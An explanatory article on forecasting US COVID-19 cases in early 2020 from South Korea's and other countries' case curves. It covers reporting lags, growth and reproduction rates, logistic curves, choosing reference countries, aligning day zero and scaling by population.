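# Forecasting United States COVID-19 cases from South Korea's curve, and the limits of cross-country comparison

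## The two epidemics in early 2020 and how case curves are read

COVID-19, the disease caused by the coronavirus SARS-CoV-2, appeared in the Chinese city of Wuhan at the end of 2019 and had reached most of the world by March 2020. South Korea had one of the first large outbreaks outside China. Its reported cases rose steeply in the second half of February 2020, then slowed sharply within about two weeks, just as the American count was starting to climb. Forecasters had very little American data, so some used South Korea's curve, which had already slowed, to project US cases. This is an analogue forecast, in which the forecaster assumes that one place, the target, will follow the path of a reference country whose epidemic came earlier.

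Case curves plot reported cases, which are infections that a test has confirmed and a health authority has counted. The total number of infections is larger, and nobody knows it exactly. As Our World in Data's *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Cases* explains, no country tests everyone, so the gap between reported cases and total infections depends heavily on how much a country tests.

### South Korea

South Korea confirmed its first case on 20 January, in a visitor from Wuhan. Cases rose slowly over the next four weeks, reaching 30 by 17 February. *Epidemiologic characteristics of early cases with 2019 novel coronavirus (2019-nCoV) disease* (Ki, 2020) describes the first 28 patients. Sixteen had brought the virus from abroad, nine had caught it from those sixteen, and only three had caught it from those nine.

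Patient 31 tested positive the next day. According to *Estimating the reproductive number and the outbreak size of COVID-19 in Korea*, contact tracers found that this patient had attended services of the Shincheonji Church of Jesus, a fringe religious group, on 9 and 16 February in Daegu, a city of 2.5 million. Health officials began checking 1,000 people from the congregation on 20 February. The national total was 433 on 22 February, Global News reported, and the government raised its disease alert to the highest level the next day. On the morning of 29 February the total was 2,931, including 909 cases added in the previous 24 hours. *The updates of COVID-19 in Korea* (2020), a bulletin from the Korea Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (KCDC), linked 53.1% of all cases so far to Shincheonji. Daegu had 2,055 cases.

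After that the daily number fell, unevenly at first. The Korean totals in *Data Analysis for the COVID-19 early dynamics in Northern Italy* (2020) give 438, 518 and 483 new cases on 5, 6 and 7 March, then 367, 248 and 131 over the next three days. Barrett (2020), in *South Korea hopes its coronavirus epidemic has peaked*, reported the KCDC's caution that officials had by then tested nearly all the church's members, so easily found cases were running out. The daily count rose to 242 on 11 March, after an outbreak at a Seoul call centre, and from about 12 March it settled at roughly 100. Daegu and the surrounding province accounted for 84% of all Korean cases as of 23 March, according to *COVID-19 in South Korea*. The Korean curve of early 2020 therefore largely reflects the outbreak in that region, including the church outbreak that produced its steepest part.

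### The United States

The United States recorded its first case at almost the same time as South Korea. Business Insider dated both countries' first cases to 20 January, although American health officials announced theirs on 21 January, according to *Initial Public Health Response and Interim Clinical Guidance* (2020). The United States also had few diagnoses over the next month. Schuchat (2020), in *Public Health Response to the Initiation and Spread of Pandemic COVID-19*, counted 14 in six states up to 23 February, twelve of them in travellers from China and two in people who lived with a patient.

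In late February doctors began to find patients who had neither travelled nor met a known case, which meant the virus was already spreading undetected. Schuchat blamed continuing arrivals from abroad, professional and social events, spread inside vulnerable facilities and trouble detecting the virus. The United States had no equivalent of South Korea's patient 31, and investigators could not trace half the outbreak to a single gathering. The count reached 100 on 2 March and about 18,000 on 20 March, and it passed 100,000 on 27 March, according to the Miami Herald's *U.S. reaches 100,000 confirmed coronavirus cases two months after start of outbreak*. Baek's *100,000 Increase in Four Days* reported 300,915 cases on the afternoon of 4 April, using Johns Hopkins University's tally.

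The table compares the two countries using one dataset, the daily situation reports of the World Health Organization (WHO). The figures come from the country lists that the news site SciTechDaily (2020) reprinted from those reports for 12, 16, 20, 24 and 31 March. The original report for 31 March (WHO, 2020) has the same Korean total.

| Date (2020) | South Korea, cumulative reported cases | United States, cumulative reported cases |
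|---|---|---|
| 12 March | 7,869 | 987 |
| 16 March | 8,236 | 1,678 |
| 20 March | 8,652 | 10,442 |
| 24 March | 9,037 | 42,164 |
| 31 March | 9,786 | 140,640 |

### Why two sources rarely give the same number

The WHO reported 10,442 American cases on 20 March, while the Miami Herald reported about 18,000 for the same day. Neither figure is a mistake. The WHO relayed counts from national governments, which took time to arrive because results passed from laboratories to local health departments and then to ministries. Johns Hopkins University's *COVID-19 Data Repository*, the source of most newspaper counts, also drew directly on state and county health departments and on news organisations. According to a summary on GitHub, it had 2,179 American cases on 13 March, three days before the WHO listed 1,678. The two sources agreed closely for South Korea. The lag in the American counts matters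 for forecasting because a sudden catch-up in reporting can look like an accelerating epidemic.

Case curves also depend on the hour at which officials end each day's count. For example, some sources put the Korean peak at 909 cases on 29 February, and others at 851 on 3 March. The 909 cases were counted from 9:00 to 9:00. KCDC's *210 additional cases have been confirmed* (2020) records two totals published on 1 March, 3,526 at 9:00 and 3,736 at 16:00. KCDC (2020) then announced that it would count at midnight from 2 March, and gave a total of 4,212.

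The Hindu reported 851 new cases, which it called the biggest daily rise to date, and only 142 the day after, for a total of 5,328. This apparent collapse came from the timing of the counts. Subtracting the 142 and then the 851 gives earlier totals of 5,186 and 4,335. The KCDC's midnight totals were 4,212 on 2 March and 4,812 on 3 March, the latter from KCDC's *600 additional cases have been confirmed* (2020), so the period covered by the 851 began partway through one official day and ended partway through the next. Counted from midnight to midnight, those two days had 600 and 516 new cases.

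The record daily count of 909 is not entirely certain to be the peak either. The Korean total rose by 686 in the fifteen hours between the 9:00 count on 1 March and the first midnight count, a faster hourly pace than on the record day. The peak can therefore be dated little more precisely than around the end of February.

Case totals also depend on the rules for who is counted. *Public Health Response to the Coronavirus Disease 2019 Outbreak* (2020) gives two totals for the United States on 23 February, 14 and 53, depending on whether the count included 39 people the government had brought home from Hubei province and the cruise ship Diamond Princess. The extreme case is China, where the total jumped from 51,174 to 70,635 overnight in mid-February, when the series began to include cases diagnosed by a doctor without a laboratory test.

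### Cumulative counts, daily counts and growth

Every number in the table is a cumulative count, the total of all cases reported so far, which can level off but cannot fall unless it is corrected. The daily count is the difference between one day's total and the next, and an epidemic's peak is the peak of the daily count. South Korea's total rose by 1,917 between 12 and 31 March, or about 101 cases a day. That period looks like a plateau on a chart of the whole epidemic, though people were still catching the virus every day. The American total rose by about 14,000 a day over the last week of March. Daily counts vary with weekends and late reports, so Our World in Data recommends comparing whole weeks.

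The growth rate is the proportional change in cases from one day to the next. If cases grow at a steady rate r, the total after t days is

C(t) = C(0) × e^(rt)

and two totals are enough to find r: take the natural logarithm of their ratio and divide by the number of days between them. From 24 to 31 March the American total multiplied by 3.34. The logarithm of 3.34 is 1.205, and a seventh of that is 0.172, which comes to growth of about 19% a day.

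Doubling time expresses the growth rate in a form that is easier to picture. Setting e^(rt) equal to 2 and solving for t gives ln 2 / r, or 0.693 / 0.172, which is 4.0 days. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, also used doubling times. In *Geographic Differences in COVID-19 Cases, Deaths, and Incidence*, Bialek, Bowen and colleagues (2020) estimated them place by place to project where each state was heading. At its pace between 12 and 31 March, South Korea's total would have taken 60 days to double.

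The same calculation gives a doubling time of 1.5 days for the United States between 16 and 20 March, but that figure is doubtful. The Johns Hopkins figures for 13 and 20 March imply about 2.3 days. Much of the apparent surge in the WHO's count was probably due to the late addition of cases that American states had already announced.

On an ordinary chart, steady percentage growth appears as a curve that keeps getting steeper. Most published COVID-19 charts therefore used a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances up the axis stand for equal multiples, so the step from 100 to 1,000 is as tall as the step from 1,000 to 10,000. Steady growth becomes a straight line, and its slope is the growth rate. Between 12 and 20 March the American total multiplied by 10.6, and between 20 and 31 March by 13.5. The second rise is nearly fourteen times as tall as the first on an ordinary scale, but almost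 the same height on a logarithmic one. Because the second rise took eleven days and the first took eight, the logarithmic line bends slightly downward, showing that percentage growth had begun to slow even as the ordinary curve steepened.

### The reproduction number

Growth rates describe case counts, while the reproduction number, R, measures transmission as the average number of people one infected person infects. An epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. *Time-variant reproductive number of COVID-19 in Seoul, Korea* notes that R shifts over the course of an epidemic as control measures, immunity and people's contacts change. R0 is the value of R at the start, when nobody is immune.

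Calculating R from r also requires the serial interval, the time between one patient falling ill and the person they infect falling ill. *Re-estimation of basic reproduction number of COVID-19 based on the epidemic curve* found a mean serial interval of 4.02 days among Korean patients. If cases multiply by R once every T days, then R = e^(rT), and the American growth rate of 0.172 gives an R of about 2.0. American cases doubled about every four days, or roughly once per serial interval, so each generation of infections was about twice the size of the one before. This estimate is rough because it applies a Korean interval to the United States, treats that interval as fixed although its standard deviation (4.92 days) was larger than its mean, and treats any rise in cases caused by more testing as a rise in infections.

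Estimates of R for South Korea vary widely, partly because they depend on which cases and dates are used. Ki estimated R at 0.48 from the first 28 patients, which would have meant the epidemic was dying out by itself, but Daegu had its outbreak ten days later. *Re-estimation of basic reproduction number* put R0 at 2.10 for the whole country, 2.40 in the church cluster and 1.92 outside it. Using the dates when officials announced cases instead of the dates when patients fell ill raised the national estimate by about half, to 3.14. *Response to COVID-19 in South Korea and implications for lifting stringent interventions* gives no estimate for the period before 30 March because it could not separate the growth of transmission from the growth of testing.

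### The S-shaped curve

No epidemic grows exponentially for long. The simplest description of one that slows down is the logistic curve:

C(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

K is the final size, the total at which the curve levels off, and t₀ is the turning point, when the daily count peaks and the total is half of K. While C is small compared with K, cases grow at almost exactly the rate r. As C approaches K, growth falls toward zero.

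South Korea fits this only loosely. If the table's last Korean figure, 9,786, is taken as the final size, the daily peak should have come at a total of 4,893 cases, which the country passed on 3 March. The actual peak of 909 new cases came at a total of 2,931, or 30% of the final size. The Korean curve rose faster than it levelled off, and it never quite went flat. *Naive Forecast for COVID-19 in Utah* (Qeadan, Honda and colleagues, 2020) allowed for this kind of asymmetry with a log-logistic curve, which uses the logarithm of time instead of time itself and so permits a long tail.

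A worse problem is that the American column contains almost no information about K, the final number of cases. At 10,442 cases, a logistic curve that will end at 500,000 and one that will end at 50 million have growth rates about 2% apart. Real case counts are too noisy to distinguish them.

### Why a country that is ahead looks like a forecast

Forecasting American cases from South Korea's curve meant assuming that R would fall as far, and as soon, in the United States as it had in South Korea. The method was to shift the Korean curve later by the lag, the number of days by which the United States trailed. Because the Korean curve had already bent, this appeared to give a peak date and a final size that the American data could not yet show. Qeadan and colleagues reasoned in this way when they projected Utah's cases from those of South Korea and Italy, remarking that the United States seemed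 to be one to two weeks behind Europe. The Bulwark's *COVID-19*, an American commentary written when Korean cases had dropped from 909 to 131, took the decline as grounds for hope of a prompt economic recovery in the United States. The virus was the same in both countries, neither population had met it before, and the early curves were alike. South Korea's total doubled about every 2.5 days in the week to 29 February, and the American total, on the newspaper figures, about every 2.8 days in the week to 27 March. But this resemblance was between the rising parts of the two curves, where one logistic curve looks much like another, and the Korean curve bent only when R fell there.

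## Choosing a country to compare with

On 16 March 2020 the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told Fox News that the United States was "where Italy was two weeks ago in terms of our numbers" and could now go in the direction of either South Korea or Italy. He was urging Americans to keep their distance and wash their hands, and said they could hope to be South Korea if they did. A forecaster, however, had to choose which of the two countries to base a prediction on.

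The "two weeks" was approximate. The Washington Examiner's *'We could be Italy'* (2020) reported that Italy had about 1,700 cases and 34 deaths two weeks earlier, while the United States now had about 4,100 and 71. The United States was nine to twelve days behind Italy by raw count, but more than two weeks behind per person, with about 12 cases per million people compared with Italy's 28 two weeks earlier. Fox News' *Surgeon general says US has reached a 'critical inflection point'* (2020) interpreted Adams as comparing death rates.

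Business Insider reported that South Korea had 8,320 cases and the United States 6,420 on 17 March. The totals were close, but South Korea had added only 84 cases that day, an increase of 1%, according to the official bulletin *84 additional cases have been confirmed* (2020). The American total had been growing by about 30% a day.

### One starting count, several forecasts

A small forecast from about 8 March shows how much the result depended on the choice of country. In *Basic Coronavirus Predictions*, a post on the blogging site Steemit, Pasha Kamyshev (2020) set out to predict the US case count for 22 March from a starting count of 554. Kamyshev looked for a country that had been at a similar stage, found the factor by which its cases grew over the next two weeks, and multiplied 554 by that factor.

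| Reference country | Its growth over two weeks | Forecast for the US on 22 March |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 150 to 7,375 (49-fold) | about 27,000 |
| China | 1,975 to 37,198 (18.8-fold) | about 10,400 |
| South Korea | 433 to 6,767 (15.6-fold) | about 8,700 |
| Actual US growth | 554 to 33,546 (61-fold) | |

Kamyshev calculated the Italian and Chinese figures. Those in the South Korean row come from the same arithmetic, applied to that country's totals for 22 February and 7 March.

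Applying Italy's growth gave a forecast of 27,000 cases, which Kamyshev thought was too high. The United States would probably contain the virus less strictly than China had, which would raise the count, but it was testing less than Italy, which would lower it. Kamyshev settled on 10,000. According to Kamyshev's *Retrospective on 2 Weeks Ago and Predictions for the Next 2 Weeks* (2020), the actual figure was 33,546, more than three times the forecast. Experts surveyed in mid-March also guessed far too low.

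The choice of country mattered much more than the choice of starting count. The University of Pittsburgh's count was 517 American cases at about the same date, and starting from that number would have lowered every forecast in the table by 7%. Changing from Italy to China lowered the forecast by more than 60%. Italy's cases had grown by about 32% a day and China's by 23%, a gap that compounded over two weeks into a 2.6-fold difference between the forecasts.

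When matching the two countries, Kamyshev also mistakenly wrote that Italy's 150 cases were a smaller share of its population than the 554 cases in the United States. They were a larger share, about 2.5 per million compared with 1.7. Matching by population would have started the forecast from an earlier, faster part of the Italian curve and made it even higher.

China was a reasonable reference country in some cases. In the same post, Kamyshev used China's growth to forecast 66,000 cases for Italy, which had about 60,000 on the forecast date. The forecast was close partly by luck, because the two weeks of Chinese growth included the mid-February jump in China's total, which came from a change in the counting rules.

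For the next round, Kamyshev used Italy as the comparison again, this time matching by population, and forecast 306,000 American cases for 5 April. Baek reported that Johns Hopkins had counted 300,915 by the afternoon of 4 April. The forecast was good, but Kamyshev chose Italy after two weeks in which the American count had followed Italy's path more closely than China's, evidence that was not available on 8 March.

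### Why the early curves matched

The logistic curve explains most of the difficulty, because its early growth is nearly exponential. Its growth rate is r(1 − N/K), where r is the initial rate, N is the number of cases so far and K is the final total. When an epidemic has reached 5% of its final size, the rate is still 0.95r. With r at 0.30 per day, roughly the American rate in early March, cases would grow by 33% a day, compared with 35% under exponential growth.

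The totals are just as hard to separate. For a logistic curve, N/(1 − N/K) grows exactly exponentially, so by the time a logistic epidemic reaches 5% of K, an exponential one that started from the same total is ahead by a factor of 1/0.95, or 5.3%. At this pace, that is about four hours of growth. South Korea's two published totals for 1 March, counted seven hours apart, differed by 6%. At that stage, the bend in the curve would therefore change the total by less than a seven-hour difference in counting time did.

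Better counting would help with that, but only if the epidemic really is logistic. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, wrote the growth of any S-shaped curve as

y′ = k × H(y) × y

where k is the initial growth rate and H is a damping factor, which starts at 1 and falls to 0 as y approaches its ceiling. The logistic curve assumes that H falls in a straight line from the very beginning. Suppose instead that H stays at 1 until the epidemic is halfway to its ceiling. Two epidemics with different ceilings then follow exactly the same path until the smaller one is half finished, and no quantity of perfect data from before that point could tell them apart.

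They also simulated a population split into two groups, one with a tenth of the people and the other with the rest. In one run, most of the larger group was immune. In the other, nobody in that group was immune, but its members took ten days to become infectious. The case curves from the two runs were indistinguishable for about 18 days and then diverged sharply. When early cases come largely from one part of a population, as South Korea's came from a church, they provide little information about what will happen in the rest.

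In a pandemic, growth slows largely because people change what they do. The logistic formula instead assumes that everyone has the same number of contacts, picked at random, and that growth slows as more of those contacts have already caught the disease. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* calls these assumptions very unrealistic. South Korea's count levelled off near 10,000 in a country of about 50 million, so it is very unlikely that the virus was running out of people to infect. If control measures and the limits of one large cluster set the Korean ceiling, there was no reason to expect the American ceiling to resemble it.

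Forecasters who fitted a logistic curve anyway tended to underestimate the epidemic's final size. Sandberg and colleagues found that early fits put the turning point close to the present and the final size near twice the current total. *Modeling the Epidemic Outbreak and Dynamics of COVID-19 in Croatia* (2020) reported that logistic curves fitted to part of the Croatian data grossly underestimated the total, while exponential ones overestimated it. According to *Logistic equation and COVID-19* (2020), the final size can be estimated only once the data no longer follow an exponential curve.

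Even a visible bend in the curve may not show that an epidemic will peak. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, modelled an epidemic in which people enter confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate p. R then falls from its starting value R0 towards R0 × p/(p + q). The curve bends while R is falling, even if R settles above 1 and the epidemic keeps growing at a slower rate. They fitted this model to Spanish data up to 29 March and got a 26% probability that confinement would produce a peak. Spain's epidemic peaked around 18 April, after the government had tightened its restrictions on 30 March. Forecasts still varied widely when they fitted the model to simulated data without noise, although in that test the model gave only a 3% probability to the wrong answer on whether the epidemic would come under control.

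A close match while cases were rising was weak evidence that a country was a good reference. Italy's early cases had tracked the exponential growth of Hubei, the Chinese province around Wuhan, but *Predicting the ultimate outcome of the COVID-19 outbreak in Italy* (2020) still raised the question of whether Italian measures could bend the curve as China's had.

### Could anyone tell Korea from Italy?

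Some people said at the time that nobody could tell which country's curve the United States was following. On 15 March, Jerry Giordano, a member of the conservative discussion site Ricochet, responded to another member who thought the United States was on exactly Italy's trajectory. In *Comparative Coronavirus Case Growth*, Giordano lined up several countries from the day each passed 200 cases. Nine days after that point, South Korea had 3,736 cases, Italy 3,089 and the United States 3,110. Giordano concluded that the reported cases could not show whether the United States was following South Korea or Italy.

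On those numbers this was right. From day zero to day nine, cases grew by an average of 38% a day in South Korea, 34% in Italy and 34% in the United States. The American figure is closer to Italy's, but South Korea had the fastest growth of the three, and its growth was about to slow. Treating rapid early growth as a sign of a bad outcome would have led to the wrong prediction that South Korea would fare worst.

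Later figures for the same three countries provide a test of the argument. They come from Giordano's post, Kamyshev's retrospective, Business Insider and the trade publication Respiratory Therapy. The last Korean figure is rounded.

| | Day 9 | Day 12 | Daily growth, day 9 to day 12 | Day 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 3,736 | 5,621 | 15% | about 8,000 |
| Italy | 3,089 | 5,883 | 24% | 27,980 |
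| United States | 3,110 | 6,420 | 27% | 80,854 |

The uncertainty Giordano described lasted about three more days. By 17 March the American count was growing nearly twice as fast as South Korea's had at the same stage. Part of that growth probably came from wider testing, and the figures come from different trackers, but the gap is large. It showed that the American curve was not flattening on South Korea's schedule, though it was still unclear whether it would flatten later.

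By day 21 the United States had almost three times as many cases as Italy had at that point, and ten times as many as South Korea. Most of the argument had been about whether the country was on Italy's path or South Korea's, but in raw counts it followed neither. Giordano had raised this possibility in a comment under the post, where he pointed out that the United States had five or six times the population of either country and might follow a track like Italy's multiplied by five.

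Giordano was less careful about Italy. Giordano rightly criticized a chart that implied growth of 33% a day, which would have put Italy at 51,644 cases on 14 March, when it had 21,157. But Giordano also judged by eye that Italy was probably close to its turning point, and suggested a final total of 40,000 to 45,000, perhaps a bit higher. Respiratory Therapy listed 80,589 Italian cases on 26 March. Like the early logistic fits, Giordano's estimate placed the turning point near the present and the ceiling at about twice the current count.

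The sceptical argument has a gap too, because it overlooks evidence other than the case curves. Even if the curves cannot separate two countries, other evidence may show that one is a better guide. Respiratory Therapy reported that by about 9 March South Korea had run 210,144 tests, Italy about 60,000 and the United States 13,953. American doctors were also already finding patients whom they could not link to any known case. Both facts made South Korea a doubtful match for the United States.

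### Choosing by procedure

Research on forecasting offers guidance on how to choose a comparison. In its best-known story, which Collins retells in *The outside view*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman asked a team writing a school curriculum how long the job would take. Everyone guessed between 18 and 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared, and the expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that none had taken less than seven years. This team took eight. The expert already knew those teams' records when making a guess much like everyone else's a few minutes earlier.

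Kahneman called a forecast built from the details of the case at hand the inside view, and one built from the record of similar cases the outside view. Collins quotes a five-step version by Lovallo and Kahneman. The forecaster picks a class of similar past cases, sets out the whole spread of their outcomes, guesses where the new case falls in that spread, estimates how reliable such guesses are, and pulls the guess back towards the average accordingly. The last step amounts to

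forecast = average + ρ × (guess − average)

where ρ is the expected correlation between guesses and outcomes. A forecaster whose guesses are worthless has a ρ of 0 and should simply forecast the average.

Kamyshev described the second forecast as an "outside view" model, but a single country provides no range of outcomes and no average to return to. *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, a study of private-equity investment decisions by Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, found that a full reference class did better than a few analogies familiar to the decision maker. In early March 2020 only a handful of countries were far enough ahead to be useful, and some of their case counts were hard to explain. Slate Star Codex's *Coronalinks 3/27/20* (2020) noted that Japan had gone from 200 cases to only 1,300 in a month with what looked like hardly any response, and that cases in Iran were by then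 doubling every 11 days, against six in Italy and four in the United States. The post offered no explanation for either. Leaving such countries out of a forecast makes the evidence look more consistent than it was.

Countries may also be too different for one country's case curve to forecast another's. A speaker in the dialogue *The Outside View's Domain* objects that Kahneman generalised over things nearly as similar as flips of the same coin, and that generalising across processes with different internal mechanisms is very different. National epidemics in 2020 shared a virus but differed in testing, restrictions and where the first clusters appeared.

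With so few candidates, a method designed for small numbers is more suitable. In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2004) argued that people without a set procedure find one analogy that supports their forecast and stop looking. In their procedure, an administrator describes the situation and recruits experts. Each expert lists as many analogies as possible, writes down the similarities and differences, rates each analogy from 0 to 10 and notes how it turned out. The administrator then derives the forecast by a fixed rule, normally using the outcome of the top-rated analogy.

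They tried this on eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a hostile takeover. Experts using unaided judgement picked the right outcome 32% of the time, compared with 28% expected by chance. Structured analogies raised that to 46%. Experts who had thought of only one analogy were right 38% of the time, and those who had thought of two or more were right 56% of the time. Eight conflicts is a small sample, and people who can name several analogies may simply know more.

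In 22 cases, one of Green and Armstrong's experts listed analogies and then made a prediction that contradicted them. Those predictions were right 25% of the time, while the mechanical rule, applied to the same experts' analogies, was right 45% of the time. Kamyshev did much the same thing when he worked out the Italian figure and then set it aside because it seemed too high. Green and Armstrong also tried pooling all the analogies, in some versions weighting them by similarity, and accuracy fell to about 40%. So there is better evidence for collecting several analogies than for averaging them, at least when the outcome is a choice among a few options rather than a number.

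A forecaster following this advice on 8 March would have listed China, South Korea, Italy, Iran and Japan. They would then have rated each country on factors that affect transmission and detection, such as how many cases had no known source, how much the country was testing and how soon it had restricted gatherings. Only then would they have worked out the American case count each country implied, because a forecaster who has already seen forecasts of 27,000 and 10,000 can find reasons for whichever looks more sensible. Italy would probably have been the best match for the United States, but not a close one, since it had run roughly 1,000 tests per million people and the United States about 43.

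The ratings can then serve as weights. Suppose Italy gets 6 out of 10 and China and South Korea get 2 each, leaving out Japan and Iran for simplicity. Because epidemics grow multiplicatively, the weights should apply to the logarithms of the growth factors, so the combined factor is 49^0.6 × 18.8^0.2 × 15.6^0.2, or about 32. That gives 17,900 cases for 22 March, which is closer to the actual count of 33,546 than Kamyshev's 10,000 but further from it than the 27,000 from Italy alone. No set of weights could have reached the actual count, because American cases grew faster than those in any of the three countries.

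## Aligning the curves and copying growth rates

After choosing a reference country, a forecaster can make the simplest analogue forecast in four steps. The forecaster first picks a day zero for each place, such as the day of its 100th reported case, and then counts the days between the two to get the lag. Third, the forecaster decides whether to adjust for population, because 1,000 cases are a much larger share of South Korea's population than of the United States'. The last step, as in Kamyshev's forecasts, is to apply the reference country's later growth to the target's latest count.

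South Korea passed 100 cases on 20 February and the United States did so 11 days later, on 2 March. With that lag, 14 March in the United States corresponds to 3 March in South Korea, when South Korea had 4,812 cases. The Korean total roughly doubled to 9,786 by 31 March. If the American total had grown at the same rate, it would have risen from about 2,500 on 14 March to about 5,100 on 11 April. It had already reached 312,249 by the morning of 5 April, according to the Salt Lake City television station Fox 13.

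### Choosing day zero

The 100th case was a common starting point. The University of Oxford's *Cumulative cases of COVID-19, by country* uses it, following a chart by John Burn-Murdoch, a data journalist at the Financial Times. Starting there leaves out the early weeks when a country has only a few cases, mostly from abroad. Counting from the first case would have made the lag between South Korea and the United States about zero, since both found their first patient around 20 January.

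Forecasters could also match the two countries on current totals, cases per million people or deaths. Ricochet's *Day 54*, posted on 14 March, gave the American count as 7.5 cases per million, or about 2,500 in all. A reader's comment mentioned the first 48 American deaths. South Korea had 44 deaths at the start of 7 March and 50 a day later, according to KCDC's *The update of COVID-19 in ROK (as of 8 March)* (2020). The table's last column shows 2,500 multiplied by the factor by which the Korean total grew from the matching date to 31 March.

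| Matched on | American figure | South Korea reached it | Lag | Forecast American total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 48 on 14 March | 7 March | 7 days | 3,600 by 7 April |
| 100th case | 2 March | 20 February | 11 days | 5,100 by 11 April |
| Total cases | 2,500 on 14 March | 28 February | 15 days | 9,800 by 15 April |
| Cases per million | 7.5 on 14 March | 22 February | 21 days | 56,500 by 21 April |

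The forecasts all use the same Korean curve but differ almost sixteenfold. A lag of 7 days puts the United States past South Korea's peak, with little growth left to copy. A lag of 21 days puts it before the steepest part of the Korean outbreak. The American total passed 56,500 in the last week of March, so even the highest forecast was far too low.

Matching on deaths helps because deaths depend less on how much a country tests. But South Korea had 72 deaths among 8,086 reported cases on 14 March, or 0.9%, while the United States had about 1.9%. The Korean figure was low partly because many patients were young. KCDC's *The updates on COVID-19 in Korea (as of 10 March)* (2020) shows that people in their twenties made up 29% of cases and none of the deaths. The United States may also have been missing more of its mild cases. Because of its higher ratio of deaths to cases, the United States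 looked further along the Korean curve when matched on deaths than when matched on cases.

The threshold also matters. *Interpreting, analysing and modelling COVID-19 mortality data* sets day zero at one death per million people. A lower threshold would make the date depend on a few early deaths, while a higher one would let each country's growth rate influence the alignment, which is a problem if the aim is to compare growth rates afterwards. The paper therefore uses the largest threshold at which growth before day zero did not significantly correlate with growth after it. South Korea reached one death per million around 9 March, when its daily cases had been falling for more than a week, so starting there would omit the whole rise of the Korean curve.

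Mother Jones' *Coronavirus Growth in Western Countries* (2020) found that the choice of starting point made little difference. It normally counted days from one death per ten million people (33 deaths in the United States and 6 in Italy), and its chart looked much the same when it counted from the first death. But it compared Western countries whose death tolls were mostly still climbing, and sliding a rising curve sideways hardly changes its slope on a logarithmic chart. The Korean curve had already bent, so sliding it by a week changed which part of the bend the forecaster copied.

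Forecasters who use a single lag also assume that the target stays the same number of days behind. *Time warping between main epidemic time series in epidemiological surveillance* used deaths in Italy and France to estimate a lag that could change over time. France began about 12 days behind Italy, but the gap then shrank sharply and settled near zero. The method has no formal justification for two separate populations, as the paper acknowledges. Still, a forecaster who kept using the original 12 days would have predicted later French waves almost two weeks too late.

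In *Alternative graphical displays for the monitoring of epidemic outbreaks*, Perneger, Kevorkian and colleagues (2020) proposed plotting new cases against total cases so far instead of against the date, which removes the need to choose a day zero. When its total was about 10,000, South Korea was adding roughly 100 cases a day. The United States averaged about 2,200 a day over the four days in which the WHO's count of its cases rose to 10,442. Plotted this way, the two epidemics are clearly different by 20 March. However, the chart cannot give the date of a peak, which is what many people wanted from the Korean curve.

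### Scaling by population

The Ricochet post explicitly adjusted for population. South Korea's curve was flattening at about 160 cases per million, so if the United States followed the same path, it would have over 50,000 cases before its curve flattened. The post also estimated about 850 deaths by then. A reply presented the Korean comparison as a best case.

Ten days later the Korean total was 9,037. South Korea had about 51.8 million people and the United States about 331 million, or 6.4 times as many, so scaling Korea's plateau by population gives roughly 58,000 American cases. The American count passed that between 24 and 27 March. By 5 April the United States had more than five times that many cases and, according to Fox 13, 8,503 deaths, ten times as many as the post estimated.

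Burn-Murdoch argued against scaling by population. The World Economic Forum's *A data visualization expert answers 5 key questions on coronavirus graphics* (2020) explains that the Financial Times left population out of its charts to show each country's trajectory. In per-capita figures, a tiny country with a few infections can rank above a large one that is struggling to contain its outbreak. The health-information site Those Nerdy Girls quotes Burn-Murdoch's summary: "Population does not affect pace of spread." Mother Jones disagreed, arguing that absolute numbers make big countries look bad simply for being big.

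While cases are growing exponentially, the disagreement is only about timing. Multiplying a curve by a factor s has the same effect as moving it in time:

s × C(0) × e^(rt) = C(0) × e^(r(t + ln s / r))

Adjusting for population shifts an exponential curve by ln s / r days, where s is the ratio of the two populations and r is the daily growth rate. This is one doubling time for every doubling in population. Mother Jones' *A Chart Q&A* (2020) used this shift to compare the United States with Germany. The United States has four times as many people, or two doublings, which gave a shift of about 1.6 weeks at the growth rate of the time. The populations of South Korea and the United States differ by 2.7 doublings, so the shift is seven or eight days at the American doubling time of about 2.8 days in late March.

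This equivalence no longer holds at the plateau, where shifting the curve sideways leaves the final total unchanged but multiplying it by 6.4 makes the total 6.4 times as large. Burn-Murdoch's argument about the pace of spread is therefore a good reason not to scale the rising part of a curve, but it is not enough to predict how large the epidemic will become. A forecaster has to make some assumption about final size, and can estimate from data how strongly case counts rise with population instead of choosing between no scaling and full scaling.

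Scaling the Korean plateau to the American population assumes that South Korea's national rate is representative, which is doubtful when one city had most of the cases. By 10 March, Daegu had 232 cases per 100,000 people and Seoul had 1.45, according to KCDC. The national rate was 14.5, far from both. Applied to the American population, Daegu's rate gives about 770,000 cases, Seoul's gives about 4,800, and the national rate gives 48,000.

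### Utah between South Korea and Italy

Qeadan and colleagues applied the method to Utah in a paper published on 16 April. They chose South Korea and Italy as the extremes of strong and weak containment, and expected Utah to fall between them.

To align the curves, they found each place's first seven consecutive days with new cases. They dated the start of that run to 16 February in South Korea, 20 February in Italy and 11 March in Utah, so Utah trailed South Korea by 24 days and Italy by 20. They did not adjust for population. Population can affect a forecast that copies percentage growth, but only through the lag.

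They then copied the daily changes. If South Korea's new cases had fallen by 10% from one day to the next, Utah's would fall by 10% on the matching day 24 days later. Their data ended on 4 April, so the Korean changes lasted until 28 April and the Italian ones until 24 April. To look further ahead, they joined Utah's real totals to the copied ones and fitted a log-logistic curve with four parameters:

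f(t) = c + (d − c) / (1 + (t/e)^b)

Here t is the number of days since the start of the series, c is the starting level and d is the final total. The parameter e is the day on which the total is halfway between c and d, and b, which is negative, sets how steeply the curve rises. Because the curve is lopsided, daily cases peak somewhat before e, which the paper calls the turning point. In the Korean version, e was 33.85, or about 6 April, while the curve is steepest around 1 April.

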